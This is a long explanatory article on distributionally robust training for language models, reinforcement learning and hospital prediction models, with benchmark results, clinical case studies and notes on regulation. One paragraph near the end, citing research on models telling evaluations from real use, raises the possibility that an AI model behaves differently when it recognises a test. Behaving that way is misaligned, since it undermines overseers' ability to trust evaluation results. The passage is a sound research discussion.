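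Most of the test problems are also mathematics, some much harder than others, so the evaluation mostly covers harder problems of the same kind. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't systematically tested distribution shift. The closest test to a new subject is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the gains were 1.1 to 5.3 points. A small separate experiment on competition mathematics measured the worst group directly. The prompt method raised single-attempt accuracy on that group from 33.9% to 39.6%, while group DRO over fixed classes of problem reached 37.7%.

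### Difficult passages within an answer

A long answer can be sound except for one bad step. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply DRO to passages within answers. Their method, DRTO, builds on reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which uses a DPO-trained model to reward each token (a word or part of a word) separately. DRTO splits each answer into at most eight passages, cutting at tokens to which the model had assigned low probability, since these often mark a new step in the reasoning. It then treats each passage as an example to reweight.

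Jin and colleagues tried a chi-square set and a KL set. For the chi-square set, they used the mean-plus-standard-deviation formula and multiplied the standard deviation by 0.32.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 mathematics examples and tested it under several changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | RTO | DRTO, chi-square | DRTO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, close to the training data | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
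| Same problems, prompt asks for reasoning | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| Same problems in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

The tests with the new prompt format and in Spanish change the form of the problems but keep their content, which makes them the cleanest tests of shift. DRTO did better than RTO on both, but its two versions gained only 0.8 and 1.6 points in Spanish, compared with 5.5 and 4.1 on the original problems. The gap between English and Spanish therefore widened from 7.2 points for RTO to 11.9 and 9.7 for DRTO. This is unsurprising, since reweighting the model's answers to training prompts can't add a language that those prompts don't use.

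When Jin and colleagues trained on the school mathematics problems themselves, the gain disappeared. RTO scored 80.2%, and DRTO scored 79.8% and 80.1%. A robust method might well help only when the test differs from the training data. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the 4.4-point gain on competition mathematics is 22 problems out of 500.

DRTO's gains on programming tasks look larger because the baseline is weak. DRTO with a KL set raised accuracy on recent competitive problems from 37.8% to 40.5%, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data also reached 40.5%. On basic Python tasks, DRTO scored 69.0% and 70.2% against RTO's 60.6%, but supervised fine-tuning scored 69.4% and DPO 70.6%. DRTO takes only 16% to 17% longer to train than RTO, so even a small real benefit could justify the extra time.

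### Following the worst source as training proceeds

The source on which a model does worst can change many times during training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, counted these changes across their experiments. The worst source changed on average 41 times per thousand steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in DPO and 20 times in reinforcement learning. They therefore measure a training method by its dynamic minimax regret over $T$ steps:

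$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k R_k(\theta_t)\;-\;T\,\min_\theta\max_k R_k(\theta),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters at step $t$. Despite the similar name, this differs from the minimax regret behind DoReMi. Excess loss subtracts a separate number for each source before taking the maximum, while dynamic regret subtracts one number afterwards. It still ranks sources by their raw losses, so in the example of chat and code it would count chat as the worst source.

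Measuring every source's loss at every step would be expensive. Their algorithm, DUCB-OGD, trains on one source at a time and uses only the loss it observes there. It picks the source with the highest value of

$$\hat R_k+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}},$$

where $\hat R_k$ is a moving average of the source's observed losses and $N_k$ counts how often the algorithm has chosen it, with recent choices counting more. With $c=1$, a source with an estimated loss of 1.0 and a count of 16 scores 1.25. A source with an estimated loss of 0.9 and a count of 4 scores 1.4, so the algorithm checks it next. If the losses are convex, the average regret per step shrinks like $(K/T)^{1/4}$ for $K$ sources, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate in general with the same limited information.

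The table compares the algorithm with equal sampling of the sources. It gives accuracy in per cent, first on the worst source or test and then on average.

| Training | Model | Worst, equal sampling | Worst, DUCB-OGD | Average, equal sampling | Average, DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Supervised | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
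| DPO | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| DPO | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| GRPO, puzzles | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| GRPO, common sense | GLM4, 9 billion | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

Accuracy on the worst source improved in all six cases, by 1.4 to 7.0 points, and average accuracy fell in three. In the DPO and GRPO experiments, the test questions came from the same sources as the training data, so these results concern unequal performance across known sources, not performance on an unfamiliar one. The supervised experiments used separate test sets, one for school mathematics and one for following instructions, but the training sources were chosen to match those skills only loosely.

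The DPO experiments also allow a comparison with AutoMixAlign, a 2025 excess-loss method by Corrado and colleagues that trains a specialist model on each source and uses the specialists' losses as the reference. The better of its two versions reached 80.3% on the worst source with Qwen and 77.4% with Llama, close to DUCB-OGD's 79.3% and 77.4%. On these three sources (code, science and several languages), the specialists brought little benefit for the extra training they required. The result might differ for sources whose lowest achievable losses are further apart.

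Zang and colleagues note that larger models and data with many more sources remain untested. The largest model in any of these four papers has 9 billion parameters. All four papers describe research experiments on models that other developers had already released, and Panaganti and colleagues, who work at Tencent, call their paper an exploratory report. None of the four papers is therefore evidence that DRO improved a model in public use.

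## Reinforcement learning against worst-case dynamics

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, so its actions determine what data it sees. A robot that turns too sharply changes what it will see next, whereas misreading one patient's X-ray doesn't change the next patient's X-ray. This dependence is mild when language models are trained on mathematics problems, because a wrong answer to one problem doesn't alter the next.

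Developers often train robots in a simulator, but the real environment may respond differently to the same action, and small differences accumulate. If a walking robot stumbles on one step in 1,000 in the simulator and one in 100 on a real floor, its chance of taking 500 steps without a stumble falls from 61% to 0.7%. A stumble also puts the robot in positions that were rare in training, where its next action may be worse.

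### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). In state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward under one $P$, such as the simulator's. A robust MDP replaces $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ and solves

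$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The set now contains ways in which the environment might respond, instead of distributions of data. If the adversary can choose the probabilities separately for every state and action, the highest guaranteed total from state $s$, written $v(s)$, satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

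$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Here $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ contains the permitted probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a busy corridor or go round it. In the simulator, the robot reaches its destination through the corridor with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck. After discounting, arriving that way is worth 10 and getting stuck is worth 0. The detour always succeeds but takes longer, so it is worth 7.5. The corridor's nominal value is $0.9\times10=9$, so an ordinary policy takes it. If the success probability may fall by up to 0.2, the corridor's worst-case value is $0.7\times10=7$, so the robust policy takes the detour. It does so whenever the allowed fall exceeds 0.15. If the real probability is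 0.8, the corridor is worth 8, and the robust policy gets 0.5 less by taking the detour.

To solve the equation for many states, an algorithm starts with any guess for $v$, computes the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, 22 passes reduce it to less than a tenth of its initial size.

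### Rectangularity

The assumption that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action is called rectangularity, because the uncertainty set is then a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, allows the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state to depend on each other, but keeps its choices for different states separate.

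Computation relies on this separation, which makes the adversary's best response in each state a small problem of its own. Without it, finding the worst case of even a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof that Grand-Clément presents, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses a system with one rewarding state. For each state, the probabilities of entering it from all the states that lead to it must sum to 1, which ties the adversary's choices together. The adversary tries to keep the system away from the reward for as long as possible, and the best way is a tour that visits each of the other states exactly once. Finding the worst case therefore reveals whether such a tour exists, and nobody knows a fast general method for that problem.

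Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that, in general, an equation of this kind solves the problem only for rectangular sets. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that even for these sets, each pass can require too much computation to be practical.

The drawback of rectangularity is that it lets the adversary combine events that never occur together. Suppose a drone flies to a customer and back, taking 10 minutes each way in still air. A tailwind saves 2 minutes and a headwind adds 3. If the wind stays the same all day, the round trip takes 21 minutes whichever way it blows. But the outward and return flights involve different states, so a rectangular set allows a headwind on both, for a total of 26 minutes. With a 24-minute battery, the robust policy rules out the trip,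 even though the drone could complete it in either steady wind. This caution is sensible if the wind can change direction during the trip.

A rectangular set can also remove the benefit of learning from experience. In an example from Grand-Clément, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions. If the chosen action works, the system moves to a state with a reward of 1, and if it fails, to a state with no reward. The system then returns to the start. The table extends the example to three uncertainty sets, with a discount factor of 0.9.

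| Permitted environments | Highest guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| One action always works and the other never does | 4.29 |
| The two success probabilities add up to 1 | 2.37 |
| The two success probabilities are unrelated | 0 |

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and an adversary sets their probabilities of success. If one action always works, the policy can try either at random and then keep to whichever works. If the probabilities only have to add up to 1, the adversary can set both to one half, and past results don't help the policy choose. If the probabilities are unrelated, which is the full rectangular case, the adversary makes both actions fail every time. Every policy then has the same worst case under the robust Bellman equation, so the equation can't be used to choose between the actions.

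### Three practical approaches

A robot's joint angles and speeds take too many values to list in a table, so practical methods train neural networks and either approximate the robust problem or replace it with an easier one. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust methods in one software library and compares them with standard ones. Most of the robust methods take one of three approaches.

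In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to disturb the policy network. In RARL, the adversary pushes the robot with limited force, for example up to 5 newtons on the foot of a simulated hopping robot. In ATLA, it alters the robot's sensor readings instead. The two networks train in turn, so the disturbances adapt to the policy's current weaknesses. As with adversarial training on images, the adversary may fail to find the worst disturbance.

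Simulator randomisation, also called domain randomisation, draws new physical parameters for each practice run. In the hopping task, Chen and colleagues varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%. The policy learns to do well on average over these simulators, so the method is closer to ERM on broader data than to DRO. For the delivery robot, suppose training draws the corridor's success probability uniformly from 0.7 to 0.9. The corridor is then worth 8 on average, which is more than the detour, so a robot trained this way would take the corridor, whereas one trained for the worst case in the same range would take the detour.

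Robust offline learning uses only recorded data, which suits tasks where practice is dangerous or expensive. RFQI applies a worst-case Bellman update, in which the adversary may move a limited amount of probability between next states, as in the corridor example. RAMBO learns a simulator from the data, then adjusts it so that the policy does worse but the simulator still fits the data. RORL penalises a policy whose decisions change sharply between neighbouring states. None of these methods can determine from the data how the environment would respond to an action that nobody tried, so they have to rely on assumptions about that response.

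### How much the methods helped

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), an earlier benchmark of over sixty tasks, described robust policies as falling short of what broad deployment requires, but it evaluated only four robust methods. Chen and colleagues' broadest test compared 14 robust and six standard methods on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving, under 220 changes in conditions. They trained most policies under normal conditions, froze them and scored them on a scale where 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is a strong reference result.

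Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest. In the walking tasks, the changes to gravity, body shape or motor strength ranged from 10% to 40%. Both kinds of method performed worse as the changes grew.

Part of this advantage comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. The table shows, in points, each robust method's gain over its own base algorithm and, separately, its gain over the average standard method.

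| Approach | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, disturbed simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered or added data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, futures generated by a learned model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

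Online methods, which keep training in a simulator, gained more over their base algorithms than offline methods did. The methods that generate futures gained only 2.5 points over the algorithm they all use, although they have the best results in the last column. Each figure in the middle column is based on only one to three methods, because several had no matching base algorithm.

Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less because the recorded data don't cover the tested conditions, and because these methods avoid unfamiliar actions. The maze test was also harder for the offline versions, which faced motors weakened to as little as 5% of normal strength, while the online versions never faced less than 60%. The online methods ATLA and its extension ATLA-SA also trained for about 5 million steps, as in their original settings, while the standard algorithm they build on trained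 for 2 million. The extra training may explain part of their gain.

### Which shifts each method withstands

Each method's designers name a shift that it should handle, such as sensor noise or changed physics. To check these claims, Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and two standard methods on Hopper, the simulated hopping robot. They applied the same 22 settings to online and offline methods, for a total of 44. The settings included noisy sensors, altered commands, weak motors, pushes and delays of up to 16 milliseconds. A few settings instead corrupted the rewards during training.

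Among online methods, simulator randomisation did best under changed physics, its intended target, and under delays in carrying out commands. ATLA-SA did best under disturbed sensor readings, its intended target, and under disturbed commands. The best offline method varied with the kind of shift. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't reliably predict its strengths. The two online leaders did perform best on their targets, but each also withstood a shift it wasn't designed for. A stated target is a poor guide to choosing among methods that share it. RARL, for example, also targets changed physics but did not lead there. These results come from one simulated robot, and the ranking may change on another.

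The choice of tests somewhat favoured simulator randomisation, because developers who know which quantities will change can randomise exactly those. In the walking tasks of the broader comparison, its training included changes of up to 10% in the same three quantities that the tests altered. The mildest tests were therefore at the edge of its training range, though the others went well beyond it.

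#### Several shifts at once

A real robot may have a worn motor, a slippery floor and a slow control loop at the same time. Chen and colleagues combined such shifts in two tasks to test ATLA-SA and RORL, which they describe as their strongest online and offline methods. In the first task, which used a hopping robot, they varied friction, weight and motor strength, added pushes and noisy commands, and delayed each command by 8 to 16 milliseconds. In the second, in which a robot arm pushes an object, they changed the physics, sensor noise and control timing, and moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

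Both methods fell below half their normal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any of its parts did alone. Changed physics was the most damaging part in both tasks. Delay was second for the hopping robot, reducing its score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls when a correction comes late. The moved goal was second for the arm, reducing its score by about a quarter.

These results are weak evidence of how well a method designed for combined shifts would do. ATLA-SA and RORL both target disturbed sensor readings. Chen and colleagues did not include simulator randomisation, the best-performing online method under changed physics, in this test. Some changes to the arm were also extreme, with parts weighing from 3% of normal to 32 times normal.

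#### Success and safety

A policy can complete its task under shift and still damage the robot. In a simulated drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues compared simulator randomisation with SPiDR, which adds a limit on how far and how often the arm may strain its joints. Under conditions outside the training ranges, both opened the drawer in 99.6% of attempts, but SPiDR stayed within the joint limit in 84% of attempts and plain randomisation in none. The policy trained with plain randomisation was not trained to respect the limit, so its failure reflects a missing objective more than a lack of robustness.

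### From simulation to physical robots

Chen and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation and used hardware measurements only to judge how realistic some of the shifts were. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, logs from the real machine showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and small errors in the commands. Both matched the second of four test levels, so the tests covered milder and more severe versions of each.

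The policy in that test was a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It kept 95% of its normal score under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. A change in brightness did almost no harm, although it altered the image much more than the blur did. The score measures how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not how often the robot would have inserted the battery.

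A simulator contains only the disturbances programmed into it. Simulated tests can show that a policy withstands a 20% loss of motor strength, but not that a worn motor behaves like a simulated motor with 20% less strength. A worn motor might also stick at low speeds or heat up during a long shift. Whether the simulator covers the real robot's behavior is the reinforcement-learning version of whether the target distribution lies in the uncertainty set. More simulated runs can't answer that question, so developers need trials on the physical robot, including some under conditions they did not use to design the simulator.

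## What robust training adds to the reliability of a deployed system

Hospitals are among the few places where researchers have checked deployed prediction models and published the results. For each failure they reported, one can ask whether an uncertainty set built beforehand would have contained the shift.

### Three hospital cases

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on data from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

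However, the network did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital system it was trained on. Its AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled AUROC was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861. Another network identified which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

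To test whether networks use this difference, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group, but the share of cases from each system varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both training systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
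| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the origin of an X-ray revealed more about the diagnosis, the network scored higher on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but tended to do worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group and 0.552 to 0.730 for the top row.

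Group DRO could have protected against this shortcut. If the groups are the four combinations of hospital system and diagnosis, its uncertainty set includes the balanced population. Indiana is outside that set. A network recognised 96% of its X-rays as Indiana's, so no mixture of the other systems' X-rays reproduces them. A Wasserstein set that keeps labels fixed also excludes Indiana at any radius, because pneumonia appears in 1.0% of Indiana's X-rays and 10.3% of the pooled training X-rays.

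Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic Systems that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

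Singh attributes the gap to what the model learned to predict, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores made after the intervention. A large enough reweighting set could include the resulting distribution, but the training data couldn't identify it, as in the census example.

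Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. They compared the health systems using the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

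| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning rather than the new model and training labels, because no site ran the model without fine-tuning. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model detects sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital. That part of the variation is a subpopulation shift, which group DRO could cover if the training records showed where each case began. But DRO doesn't determine where a hospital should set its threshold. If Michigan had used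 Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

### Validation and monitoring at the site

Testing the model on the hospital's own patients needs no uncertainty set, because the data come from the target distribution. It would have revealed all three problems. But it requires enough labelled cases, which are hard to collect for rare diseases. With Indiana's 39 cases, the interval around the AUROC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

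Local validation also covers only the period of the test. Hospitals can monitor for later changes, but outcomes may arrive too late to be useful, so some monitors work without them. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built one for a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. It compares the model's recent predictions with those for the original population, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

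$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]+\mathbb{E}[k(v,v')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)].$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are predictions for random patients from the original population, $v$ and $v'$ are predictions for recent patients, and $k$ measures how similar two predictions are. If the distributions match, predictions are on average as similar across the two populations as within them, and the result is zero.

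Subasri and colleagues tried this on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. It did not detect a shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another blood test.

This kind of monitor can miss a harmful shift. Under the concept shift in the pneumonia example, the share of patients with a shadow didn't change, so the shadow rule's predictions looked the same even though its accuracy had fallen. The monitor can also raise an alarm under covariate shift when the model needs no change.

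*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. In all of them, the predicted risks drifted away from the observed ones, often before the systems became worse at ranking patients. Missing inputs and delayed data gave early signs of trouble, and such workflow changes were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patient population were. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an uncertainty set describing only patients could omit an important cause of failure.

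### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy on the new data rather than only detecting a change. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled validation data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right for 92% of validation patients, the threshold is set so that the model's confidence exceeds it for 92% of them. If its confidence exceeds the threshold for only 80% of new patients, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Another method measures how often different models agree, since agreement and accuracy often fall together.

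*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such estimators on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracies, and called an estimator effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, but only two were effective on the tumour slides from a new hospital.

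The results were worst where spurious features were strong. One estimator was effective on Waterbirds, one on the CheXpert chest X-rays and none on CelebA. In each case, the test data came entirely from a group on which models tend to do badly, such as blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that confidence does not reveal these errors because models are often confident when they misclassify such images.

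The invented hospital C, where the portable machine's mark usually indicates the wrong label, is an extreme case. A model that follows the mark can report 85% confidence for every patient, which matches its accuracy at the training hospitals. At hospital C, its confidence is still 85%, but its accuracy is 10%.

But spurious features may not explain every failure on these datasets. One estimator compares the mix of predicted classes with the mix in the validation data and estimates low accuracy when they differ greatly. The Waterbirds test contained only waterbirds, so a perfect model would predict a single class and receive a low accuracy estimate. The estimator's correlation with true accuracy was −0.96, so it ranked the models in almost exactly reverse order.

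Robust training might make accuracy easier to estimate. On PACS, the average correlation was 0.55 for models trained with ERM and 0.57 to 0.62 for models trained with four domain generalisation methods. None of the four was DRO, and the differences are small.

### Prediction sets and abstention

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs $n$ labelled calibration examples that the model didn't train on. Each example gets a score, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gave the true answer. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score. The set for a new patient contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

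With 99 calibration patients, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new patient comes from the same distribution, that patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is, but not if the new patient comes from a different distribution.

The table shows how often the method's set contains the true diagnosis in the pneumonia example, given a large calibration sample from the home hospital.

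| | Target of 90% | Target of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 92% | 96% |
| Covariate shift | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Label shift | 87.5% | 90% |
| Concept shift | 86% | 98% |

At the 90% target, every patient gets a single answer, so coverage equals the accuracy of the shadow rule and misses the target under all three shifts. At the 95% target, patients with a shadow get both answers, and coverage misses the target only during the epidemic.

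Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift by reweighting the calibration scores, provided that the user knows how much more or less common each input has become. Cauchois and colleagues (2020) applied DRO to this problem by choosing a threshold that works for every distribution in an f-divergence set, but the resulting prediction sets can be too large to be informative. Over a chi-square set of radius 0.3, which is large enough to contain the epidemic, the 95% prediction sets in the table have a guaranteed coverage of only 81%. To guarantee 95%, the method would have to list both answers for every patient.

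When the set contains both answers, the model in effect abstains and leaves the decision to a doctor. At home, it would abstain for the 20% of patients who have a shadow, and its error rate on the others would be 5%, compared with 8% if it answered for everyone. During the epidemic, however, it is wrong for 17% of the patients it still answers for, compared with 12.5% without abstention, because it keeps answering confidently for patients who are ill but have no shadow.

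Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem in real models in 2020. On five image and text datasets, abstaining on uncertain cases improved average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups and sometimes lowered accuracy on the worst group. When they first used group DRO to make accuracy more equal across groups, abstention helped every group. This is some of the clearest evidence that robust training can improve another safeguard, though it comes from benchmarks with known groups.

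### Retraining

Retraining can use data from the new distribution once a shift has occurred, while DRO has to be applied beforehand. In the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues simulated updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift, which improved predictions during the pandemic. The simulation used historical records in which the outcomes were already known. A real hospital would have to wait up to two weeks for each outcome and would depend on the old model in the meantime.

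Retraining can also be the wrong response. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause first. If a data feed has stopped delivering blood test results, for example, the hospital should repair the feed. If the cause is a real change in patients, splitting the accuracy drop as Cai and colleagues do can indicate whether old data are still useful.

The large benchmarks of robust training compare training methods on fixed test data. They don't measure how much DRO adds at a hospital that already validates, monitors and updates its model. DRO probably helps most before new labels arrive, and for small known groups whose errors hardly affect the average. On tabular data, a few labelled examples from the target distribution have often helped more than a different loss, but someone has to collect them first.

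### When the objective is wrong

DRO bounds the loss the developer specified. If Epic had trained its first sepsis model with DRO, the model would have been more robust at predicting when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals needed a warning before that point.

A model can do well in a test at a new hospital even if it has learned the wrong objective. Zech and colleagues describe X-ray models for detecting a collapsed lung that may learn to look for the chest tube used to treat it. Such tubes are common everywhere, so the model may do well at many hospitals while missing patients who haven't yet been treated. Group DRO could help only if someone suspected the problem and labelled which patients had a tube.

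In reinforcement learning, researchers call a related failure goal misgeneralisation. The system remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different aim from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained player still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right, often ignoring the coin. The reward was correct, but the player could earn it in training by learning either to get the coin or to go right.

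Robust training can help here if some of the available levels, such as ones with a moved coin, separate the two aims. Without such levels, no choice of weights can distinguish them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training that minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best achievable reward in the same environment. They proved that a policy close to the optimum for this objective can't misgeneralise in their setting, whereas one trained for the highest average reward can. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were less prone to misgeneralisation than simulator randomisation, but they didn't always find the optimal policy.

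Language models add another difficulty, because they can sometimes tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish evaluation transcripts from ordinary ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, good test results are weak evidence about its behaviour in use. Training on the worst-scoring tests wouldn't solve this, since it only reweights situations that the model may already recognise as tests.

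### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their environment, and providers may use backup plans, for example, to achieve this. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold or a training method. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

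The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is voluntary. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. Organisations that follow it should show that a system is valid and reliable before deployment, document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions it was developed under, and monitor it in production.

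A DRO result could support a provider's case under either document, but only for the distributions in its uncertainty set. A hospital can compare a claim such as "at most 14% errors if up to half the patients are in intensive care" with its own records. A claim such as "at most 14% errors within a chi-square radius of 0.1" is much harder to check, because few hospitals could say whether they fall within that radius. Neither claim replaces measuring accuracy at the site or shows that performance will remain consistent over the system's lifetime.
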